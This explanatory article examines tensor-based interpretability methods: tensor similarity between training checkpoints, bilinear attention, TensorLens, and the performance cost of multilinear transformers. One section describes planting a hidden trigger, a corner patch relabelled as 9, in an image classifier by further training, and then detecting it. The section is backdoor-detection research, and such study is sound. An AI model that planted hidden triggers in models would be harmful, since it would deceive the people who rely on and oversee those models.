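Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues first tested tensor similarity on a change they made themselves. The model had a linear embedding, one bilinear layer with 256 hidden units and a linear output layer, without biases or normalisation. They trained it on SVHN house numbers, starting with the digits 0 to 4 and adding the others one at a time. They then continued training on all ten digits as a control, removed the 9s, and brought them back. Each stage lasted 20 epochs.

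They then compared checkpoints from every stage with one another. Tensor similarity separated the stages with 9s from those without, and the model that had forgotten the 9s resembled the model from before it had learned them. The class 9 tensors from before learning and after forgetting were nearly orthogonal to those from stages that included the digit. This pattern was much less clear in the cosine of the raw weights and in CKA, a common measure of whether the same pairs of inputs get similar outputs in both networks.

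A variation of the experiment used a second model, trained with a different random seed on a different subset of SVHN, to test whether the change looks the same in another training run. The second model's weight tensor from before it learned the 9s was subtracted from its tensor afterwards. The similarity between this difference and the first model's checkpoints rose when the first model learned the 9s, dropped when it forgot them and recovered later. Comparing raw weights in this way would require matching the two models' hidden units first. The result makes it less likely that the measure merely tracks how far the weights have moved within one run.

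Losing a whole class is a large change, however, and measuring accuracy on pictures of 9s should also reveal it. The experiment tests whether the measure works in a case where the answer is known.

### From memorising to a general rule

In the second experiment, a bilinear model learned addition modulo 113. The input is two numbers, each encoded as 113 entries, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained the model for 100,000 steps on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs and held out the rest. Networks trained on this task often show grokking, in which they memorise the training pairs first and generalise to the others much later.

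Earlier research found that networks solve the task with waves. For a frequency k, the score of answer c contains a term like cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest when c is the correct sum. A bilinear layer suits this solution because the addition formulas for sine and cosine expand this term into products of a function of a and a function of b. The embedding weights show which frequencies a model uses.

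The similarities between checkpoints formed three blocks, corresponding to the initial weights, the memorising phase and the final solution. According to a forum post by the researchers, tensor similarity also followed gradual changes in the frequencies later in training.

Two features of the task limit what the result shows. The task has only 12,769 possible inputs, so comparing the models' outputs on all of them would be exact. The weight tensor also contains many entries that never affect the output on a valid input. Each interaction matrix has 226 × 226 entries, and 25,312 of them, about half, multiply two different input entries that represent the same number, at least one of which is always 0. Because of these matrix entries, two models could agree on every possible sum and still have a similarity well below 1.

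### A hidden trigger

In the third experiment, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues took a trained SVHN model and continued training it on data in which 10% of the images had a small patch in one corner and the label 9. The model learned to classify 96% of images with the patch as 9. Ordinary tests would miss this change because the model's accuracy on normal images, 85% in training and 81% in testing, would not look suspicious.

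To summarise each measure, they took the average similarity between checkpoints from the same period (before or after the change) and subtracted the average similarity between checkpoints from different periods. A larger separation means that the measure distinguishes the two periods more sharply:

| What is compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on normal images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
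| Whole weight tensor | 0.24 |
| Tensor of class 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the patch | 0.62 |

Outputs on images with the patch give the clearest signal, but producing them requires knowing the patch. Tensor similarity gives a weaker signal without any images. The class tensors also help to locate the change. In the forum post, the researchers acknowledge that choosing class 9 in advance would be cheating, but one can compare the tensors for all ten classes to see which changed. Class 4 also changed, which they suspect is because 4s look like 9s.

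The advantage over raw weights is less certain than it looks in the table. The measures may spread over different ranges, so 0.24 is not necessarily stronger evidence than 0.15. Comparing the two would require knowing how much each separation varies between training runs. All checkpoints here also come from a single run, in which the hidden units mostly stay in place, so the comparison of raw weights avoids its main weakness. The researchers call that comparison a reasonable baseline for this task.

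Using the measure as an alarm would also require a trusted earlier checkpoint for comparison, which someone who downloads only the finished model doesn't have. Because any further training changes the tensor to some extent, it would also require a typical value for harmless fine-tuning.

### A small language model

The last experiment used a language model with two attention layers and no MLP layers. Its attention used products instead of softmax, which kept the model multilinear apart from a scalar normalisation at the end. The model had about 2.9 million parameters and was trained on roughly 3.9 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues saved 101 checkpoints, which gave 5,050 pairs to compare.

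The score for how well the model had learned common short sequences of tokens kept changing for most of the training. Tensor similarity divided the checkpoints into several blocks with sharp boundaries. The other measures (the cosine of the raw weights, the similarity of the activations and of the outputs on text, and the similarity of the outputs on Gaussian inputs) separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest.

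The last baseline is puzzling because, in theory, the similarity of outputs on Gaussian inputs equals a tensor similarity that includes all the trace terms. The sharper blocks may therefore come from how the plain inner product weights the polynomial's terms, or from sampling error in the baseline, rather than from any general advantage of comparing weights over comparing outputs.

It is also unclear what the blocks mean. In the first three experiments, the researchers knew when the function had changed and roughly how, but here they write that they did not explore what the differences correspond to. The experiment shows that the calculation is feasible for a small transformer, but not that the boundaries mark changes in how the model uses language.

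### Inputs that never occur

Unlike images of Gaussian noise, real images have non-negative pixels, and their neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used a toy task to test how much such differences matter. In the task, a bilinear model had to find the position of the second-highest of four numbers. They trained five models on each of nine input distributions, compared checkpoints by tensor similarity and by their outputs on the training distribution, and calculated the correlation between the two measures.

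The correlation was above 0.9 for eight distributions, including one with correlated inputs. For the ninth, in which the last number was always −10, it was 0.61. The last position is then almost never the answer, so many weights hardly affect the result but still contribute to the tensor.

The ninth case may be typical of images. In MNIST, for example, pixels near the border are almost always blank. *Not all solutions are created equal* describes the general problem, which is that changing the first layer's weights in any direction that the data never use leaves every output on the data the same. Tensor similarity counts all such changes. Four inputs are too few to show how large this effect is for images with 1,024 pixels, where most possible combinations of pixel values never occur.

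A commenter on the forum post raised the same concern about language models. Most strings of tokens are nonsense, so differences in how two models respond to random strings could account for most of their measured dissimilarity. The researcher who replied considered sensitivity to such strings an advantage. This is reasonable when looking for a hidden trigger, which is designed to be absent from normal data, but less helpful when judging whether two models write equally well.

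The reply also pointed out that the definition allows other inner products, such as one based on a dataset's covariance matrix. This only requires replacing the identity matrix at the start of the recursion. If the new matrix contains the averages of all products x_i x_j over the data, directions in which the data have no component no longer count. But the measure then depends on data again, and it still ignores the averages of products of three or more inputs, which affect the outputs of even a single bilinear layer.

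### From a changed class to a changed mechanism

Knowing that class 9 changed does not explain how the model now recognises a 9. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they demonstrate detection more thoroughly than they identify the components responsible. For a single bilinear layer, one could subtract the old interaction matrix of class 9 from the new one and compute the eigenvectors of the difference. If the method works well, one of these eigenvectors should show the patch in the corner. For deeper models, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues propose applying tensor similarity to individual paths through the network.

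In the forum discussion, one of the researchers said they had struggled to find a decomposition with meaningful parts. They favoured a format that gives each output direction its own low-rank interaction matrix, so that everything contributing to the same direction stays together. They also thought that the orthogonality of singular vectors makes it harder to find descriptions with few parts and few connections between them.

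The main limitation is that the method works only for multilinear models, which excludes most networks in use. Measures for ordinary networks lack some of its advantages. For ReLU networks, *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) compares the regions of the input space in which each unit is active, but it estimates these regions from sampled data. Lin and colleagues train a separate network to predict, from the weights alone, how similar the activations of two layers are. It works for two standard types of image model, ResNets and vision transformers, including trained models it was not trained on. Its predictions are estimates of similarity on a fixed set of reference images, so they cannot prove that two networks compute the same function.

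Two models with a tensor similarity of exactly 1 can still compute their scores by different steps, because equal functions can have different internal representations, as Lin and colleagues also point out.

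## Transformers written as tensors, and what the change of architecture costs

A language model is also a classifier, whose classes are the tokens (words or parts of words) in a fixed vocabulary. Given a text, it computes one score for each token. The small language model in the tensor similarity experiments has 4,096 classes. A program can pick the token with the highest score, but more often it draws the next token at random, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Adding the same number to every score still leaves these probabilities unchanged, but doubling every score makes the most likely tokens even more likely.

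If the layers of a language model only multiplied and added, every token in the vocabulary would have a class tensor. Standard transformers contain three operations that prevent this.

The first is the softmax in attention layers. From each token's vector, an attention layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v, all of them linear functions. Its output at token i is a weighted average of the values v_j of that token and the earlier ones, with weights

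exp(⟨q_i, k_j⟩) / Σ_m exp(⟨q_i, k_m⟩).

The second is normalisation, which divides each token's vector by a measure of its size. The third is the activation in gated MLP layers, usually swish(t) = t/(1 + e^(−t)).

None of these operations is a polynomial. A non-constant polynomial in one variable grows without limit in both directions, but softmax weights stay between 0 and 1, a normalised vector stays the same size when its input grows, and swish(t) approaches 0 for very negative t. So, except for special choices of weights, no fixed tensor contracted with copies of the input can reproduce the scores. One can either change the model so that it has a fixed tensor, or keep the model and let the tensor depend on the input.

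### Attention without softmax

A bilinear layer can take the place of a gated MLP layer. For attention, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues replace each softmax weight with the product of two inner products, which have separate queries and keys:

a_ij = ⟨q_i, k_j⟩ ⟨q′_i, k′_j⟩, and the output at token i is Σ_{j≤i} a_ij v_j.

Each inner product has degree two in the token vectors, so the weight has degree four and the output has degree five. A transformer must also encode the order of the tokens. The usual method rotates queries and keys by angles that depend only on position, so it leaves the degree unchanged.

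Suppose a text has two tokens, each represented by a single number, and all the layer's weights are 1. At the second token, bilinear attention gives

x₂²(x₁³ + x₂³).

For x = (1, 2) this is 36, and for (2, 4) it is 1,152, 2⁵ times as much. Softmax attention gives about 1.88 and 4.00, because it always returns a weighted average of the two values. Bilinear attention weights can be negative and need not add up to 1.

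The identity for rank-one tensors turns the product into a single inner product, a_ij = ⟨q_i, k_j⟩⟨q′_i, k′_j⟩ = ⟨q_i ⊗ q′_i, k_j ⊗ k′_j⟩. If queries and keys have d entries, the matrix of all weights (before masking later tokens) has rank at most d², however long the text is. A softmax pattern can have full rank, so bilinear attention is less expressive on long texts.

The tensor form of attention can take less computation on long texts, because one can keep a running sum of the products of k_j ⊗ k′_j with v_j and apply each query to that sum. For n tokens, this takes on the order of nd³ steps, while comparing all pairs of tokens takes n²d. With d = 128, the running sum needs fewer steps once the text is longer than d² = 16,384 tokens.

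### The degree after several layers

Stacking layers multiplies their degrees. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, contribute only terms of lower degree. The maximum degrees are:

| Number of blocks | Bilinear MLPs only | Bilinear attention only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 25 | 100 |
| 6 | 64 | 15,625 | 1,000,000 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 244,140,625 | 10¹² |

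The model in the checkpoint study has two attention layers, so its scores have degree 25. Its input is up to 512 tokens of 256 numbers each, which gives every class tensor about 10¹²⁸ entries. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model that interpretability researchers still use widely, has twelve blocks. In a multilinear version of it, the degree would be up to a trillion.

Normalisation is harder to replace, because deep stacks of products are unstable without it. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues normalised only once, just before the output layer, dividing by the root mean square of the first token's vector. Each token's vector depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the divisor depends only on the first token of the text and rescales all scores equally. It is less clear whether a twelve-layer model can train with so little normalisation, as a two-layer model can.

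### One tensor for each input

Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026), in *TensorLens*, keep the standard transformer instead. They run it on a text X, record certain numbers along the way, and then treat those numbers as constants:

| Part of the model | Recorded numbers | Remaining linear step |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | softmax weights | a weighted sum of transformed tokens |
| Normalisation | standard deviation of each token's vector | subtracting the mean and rescaling |
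| Activation φ(z) | the ratio φ(z)/z | multiplying z by that ratio |
| Residual connection | none | adding the layer's input |

With the recorded numbers held constant, every layer is linear, and so is the whole model. For L tokens with D numbers each, its output is

F(X)(i, a) = Σ T_X(i, a, j, b) X(j, b), summed over j and b,

plus a constant from the biases. T_X has order four at any depth. Its modes are the output token i, the output coordinate a, the input token j and the input coordinate b. A matrix over tokens could describe an attention pattern and a matrix over coordinates could describe an MLP layer, but a transformer mixes both.

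For a ReLU, φ(z)/z is the gate, so in a plain ReLU network the same construction gives the affine template described earlier, which holds throughout a region of inputs. But softmax weights generally change whenever the input does, so T_X is guaranteed to give the correct output only at X.

The two-token example shows how misleading T_X can be for inputs near X. At (1, 2), the softmax weights are about 0.12 and 0.88. If these weights are frozen, lowering x₁ from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 0.12. In the real layer, lowering x₁ also reduces the attention it receives, so the output rises by 0.08.

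T_X covers all the layers together, but it is a local explanation because it describes the computation for only one text. *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, a survey from August 2026, instead calls it a global description of the model.

Atad and colleagues also prove an error bound for inputs near X. If the input changes by ε, they show that the error of T_X is at most

‖T_X‖ ‖ε‖ + ‖F(X + ε) − F(X)‖.

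The bound provides little assurance, because its second term is the change in output that T_X should predict. A description that ignored ε and always returned F(X) would satisfy the bound even if the first term were removed.

T_X is also large, with almost 10 billion entries for 128 tokens of 768 numbers each. Atad and colleagues therefore reduce the D × D block for each pair of tokens to one number, either the block's norm or its product with the actual input and output vectors. Another option is to multiply by the output weights of one class, which gives each input token's contribution to that class's score. These contributions add up to the score except for the biases. Like Shapley values, they are exact only relative to a convention, here the choice of what to freeze.

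### Masking tokens and decoding relations

Atad and colleagues tested whether T_X identifies the tokens that matter. They masked up to 30% of the input, starting with the tokens with the highest contributions, and measured how much the model's final vector changed. A larger change means a better ranking. The comparison methods multiplied or averaged attention weights across layers, and some also accounted for values and normalisation.

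On DeiT-Base, an image transformer, the version with input and output vectors scored above 0.82, while every comparison method scored below 0.6. On film reviews with BERT, a text model in which each token can attend to the whole text, the same version scored above 0.158 and the other methods scored below 0.09. None of the comparison methods used gradients, so the test does not show that T_X ranks tokens better than common gradient-based attributions.

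For models that predict the next token, the advantage disappeared:

| Model | Best version of T_X | Best average of attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 3.708 | 3.708 |
| Pico-570M | 0.223 | 0.225 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.892 | 0.934 |

Atad and colleagues report that their method always came first or second, but on Phi-1.5 two of the averages beat it on this measure. They suggest that next-token prediction depends mostly on nearby tokens, which would make masking tests less informative. Gemma3-270M is also a next-token model, but when they trained it to classify film reviews, T_X scored 0.049 and the best alternative 0.024. This result fits their explanation, so the task may matter more than the architecture.

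In a second experiment, Atad and colleagues used T_X beyond the text it came from. They took sentences that express the same relation, such as a profession and its usual workplace, and averaged the tensors of three of them. They then applied the average to new subjects and checked whether the results matched Pythia-1B's answers. On most relations, they matched more often than the results of a linear map based on the model's gradients. For the relation between occupations and ages, both methods were close to random guessing.

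This is better evidence that T_X captures something reusable, but the conditions were favourable. Hernandez and colleagues had designed the gradient method for vectors from the middle of a model, but here it had to start from the input vectors. The test also included only sentences of equal length for which the correct answer was among the model's 20 most likely tokens.

### The cost of bilinear MLPs

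Changing a model's architecture can reduce its performance, but there is fairly good evidence that models with bilinear MLP layers learn about as well as standard ones. Noam Shazeer compared several gated layers in language models in 2020. According to Pearce and colleagues' summary, bilinear layers did better than ReLU layers and almost as well as SwiGLU, the swish-gated layer that many open models now use.

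Pearce and colleagues repeated the comparison with six-layer models of about 30 million parameters, trained on children's stories. ReGLU is a gated layer with ReLU in place of swish. The final losses, where lower is better, were:

| | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Equal training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less training data. Bilinear layers need less computation per step, and with equal training time the difference almost vanished. Pearce and colleagues note that faster code for the activations could restore SwiGLU's advantage.

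They fine-tuned TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model already trained on three trillion tokens, to convert it. Its activation function is t/(1 + e^(−βt)) with β = 1. At β = 0 the function is t/2, which makes the layer bilinear up to a factor. They lowered β to zero over 120 million tokens and trained for another 280 million. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained on the same text with its activation unchanged, and the gap was still shrinking. This difference means that the converted model gives the correct next token about 5% less probability, as a geometric mean. They tried only one schedule, so a different one might reduce the loss.

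All these models keep softmax attention and normalisation, so each MLP layer can be written exactly as a tensor, but the whole model cannot. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues cite Shazeer, and Pearce and colleagues, as evidence that multilinear models can be competitive with the best standard ones, but the comparisons support this only for the MLP layers.

### The cost of bilinear attention

In a 2026 forum post, one of the researchers behind tensor similarity also tested the attention layers, using four models of about 500 million parameters trained on web text. The models combined SwiGLU or bilinear MLPs with softmax or bilinear attention. The choice of MLP made almost no difference to how many batches of text a model needed to reach a loss of 3.0, but bilinear attention needed about 4% more data than softmax attention.

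In the post's experiments, softmax attention ran much faster because it used specialised GPU code, and the researcher assumed that comparable code would make a step of bilinear attention equally fast. The 4% figure therefore covers only the extra data that bilinear attention needs, and the difference in time is unknown. The models with bilinear attention also had about 10% more parameters, because they need a second set of queries and keys. However, the running-sum method could make bilinear attention faster on very long texts, and a better design than this simple one may exist. The researcher estimates that bilinear attention could be anywhere from 15% worse to 10% better than softmax attention.

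In earlier runs at the size of GPT-2 small, the bilinear versions did much worse. The researcher suspects that the training code was tuned for softmax attention at that size, so the results may not mean that bilinear versions catch up as models grow. With only one model per combination at 500 million parameters, a 4% difference is also hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between training runs.

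These models are also not fully multilinear, because they normalise the token vectors in each layer, as well as the queries and keys. The runs therefore measure how much performance is lost by removing softmax and swish. An exact class tensor would also require removing or simplifying the normalisation, and the runs do not show how that would affect performance.

Production models have tens to hundreds of billions of parameters, according to *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, so even the converted TinyLlama is small by comparison. The survey lists scaling as an open problem for tensor-based language models, partly because training them from scratch at several sizes costs more than most academic groups can afford. It also notes that GPUs handle chains of small tensor operations poorly. This mainly affects models whose weight matrices consist of many small tensors, whereas a bilinear layer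 uses the same large matrix products as an ordinary gated layer.

### What tensor transformers have explained so far

Most of the evidence on usefulness comes from models smaller than those in the performance tests. The negation circuit involves one MLP layer of a model for children's stories, and the checkpoint study detected changes in a two-layer model without explaining them. In a second forum post from 2026, the researcher who ran the 500-million-parameter tests wrote that even a tensor transformer the size of GPT-2 small could not yet be interpreted. Work on one language task and some toy algorithmic tasks was also proving very hard, despite the exact algebra. The researcher therefore does not yet present such models as a safe alternative to standard ones.

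One reason for the difficulty is how quickly the number of terms grows. Consider bilinear layers with residual connections and no attention, so that each layer turns its input z into z + B(z, z). After one layer, the output is the sum of x and B₁(x, x). The second layer adds B₂ applied to every pair of these terms, which makes five terms. There are 20 terms after three layers, 230 after four, 26,795 after five and about 359 million after six. Each term describes one way in which the layers can feed into one another. Many of them may be negligible, but someone still has to identify which ones. In the discussion of the first post, the researcher said that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had tried to interpret ordinary networks by separating terms of different degrees. The researcher thought the same approach would fail for tensor transformers because the number of terms grows exponentially.

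Some questions do become easier. People sometimes steer a language model by adding a fixed vector d to its hidden vector x. In a bilinear layer with a symmetric B, the result is

B(x + d, x + d) = B(x, x) + 2B(x, d) + B(d, d).

The last term depends only on the weights and d. The middle term is linear in x, so one can calculate in advance how d interacts with any other direction. In a ReLU layer, adding d can turn gates on or off, and which gates change depends on x.

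*Tensor Methods for Language Models* divides its field into seven stages, from splitting text into tokens to interpreting the finished model. It calls interpretability the second least developed stage, ahead of only tokenisation, for which it found no tensor methods. Besides a translation of earlier work into tensor diagrams, it discusses only three works on interpretability: bilinear MLPs, TensorLens, and PolySAE, which adds products of features to sparse autoencoders. It also calls interpretability the most promising stage, based on its potential rather than its results. The survey cautions that the factors of a decomposed language model do not automatically correspond to topics or grammatical roles.

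### Test beds or replacements

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues accept that nobody will have a reason to adopt multilinear models at scale if they can't match standard ones. The researcher behind the 500-million-parameter runs likewise doubts that leading developers would use an architecture that scales, say, 50% worse. Making a model easier to interpret could reduce performance further, because training would have two aims. A loss of 4% or even 15% might be acceptable if it gave us a model that people could understand, but no one has yet shown this for a language model of useful size.

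Both also defend multilinear models as test beds, arguing that these models are complex enough to learn real tasks but still allow exact algebraic analysis of their weights. If a method can't explain how a tensor transformer performs a task, softmax and gates can't be the cause, so the failure points to a problem with the method or its concept of explanation. The exact formula also lets researchers check a proposed explanation on all inputs, which isn't possible with a standard model.

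Success on a test bed is harder to interpret. A bilinear layer differs from SwiGLU only by the swish function, and the two share some tendencies. For example, a hidden unit in either layer can write a vector with either sign, so it can store two opposite features in one direction. Results about MLP layers may therefore carry over. Attention differs more, because softmax tends to concentrate on a few tokens while bilinear attention spreads over many. A circuit that depends on finding one particular earlier word could look quite different in the two architectures.

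Tensor transformers might also be useful without replacing the largest models. The researcher suggests training smaller ones for single tasks where mistakes have serious consequences, such as driving, and accepting lower general ability in return for reliability. These models would not need to perform as well, but they would need to be interpreted more fully, since a partial explanation of a driving system would leave some of its failures unexplained.
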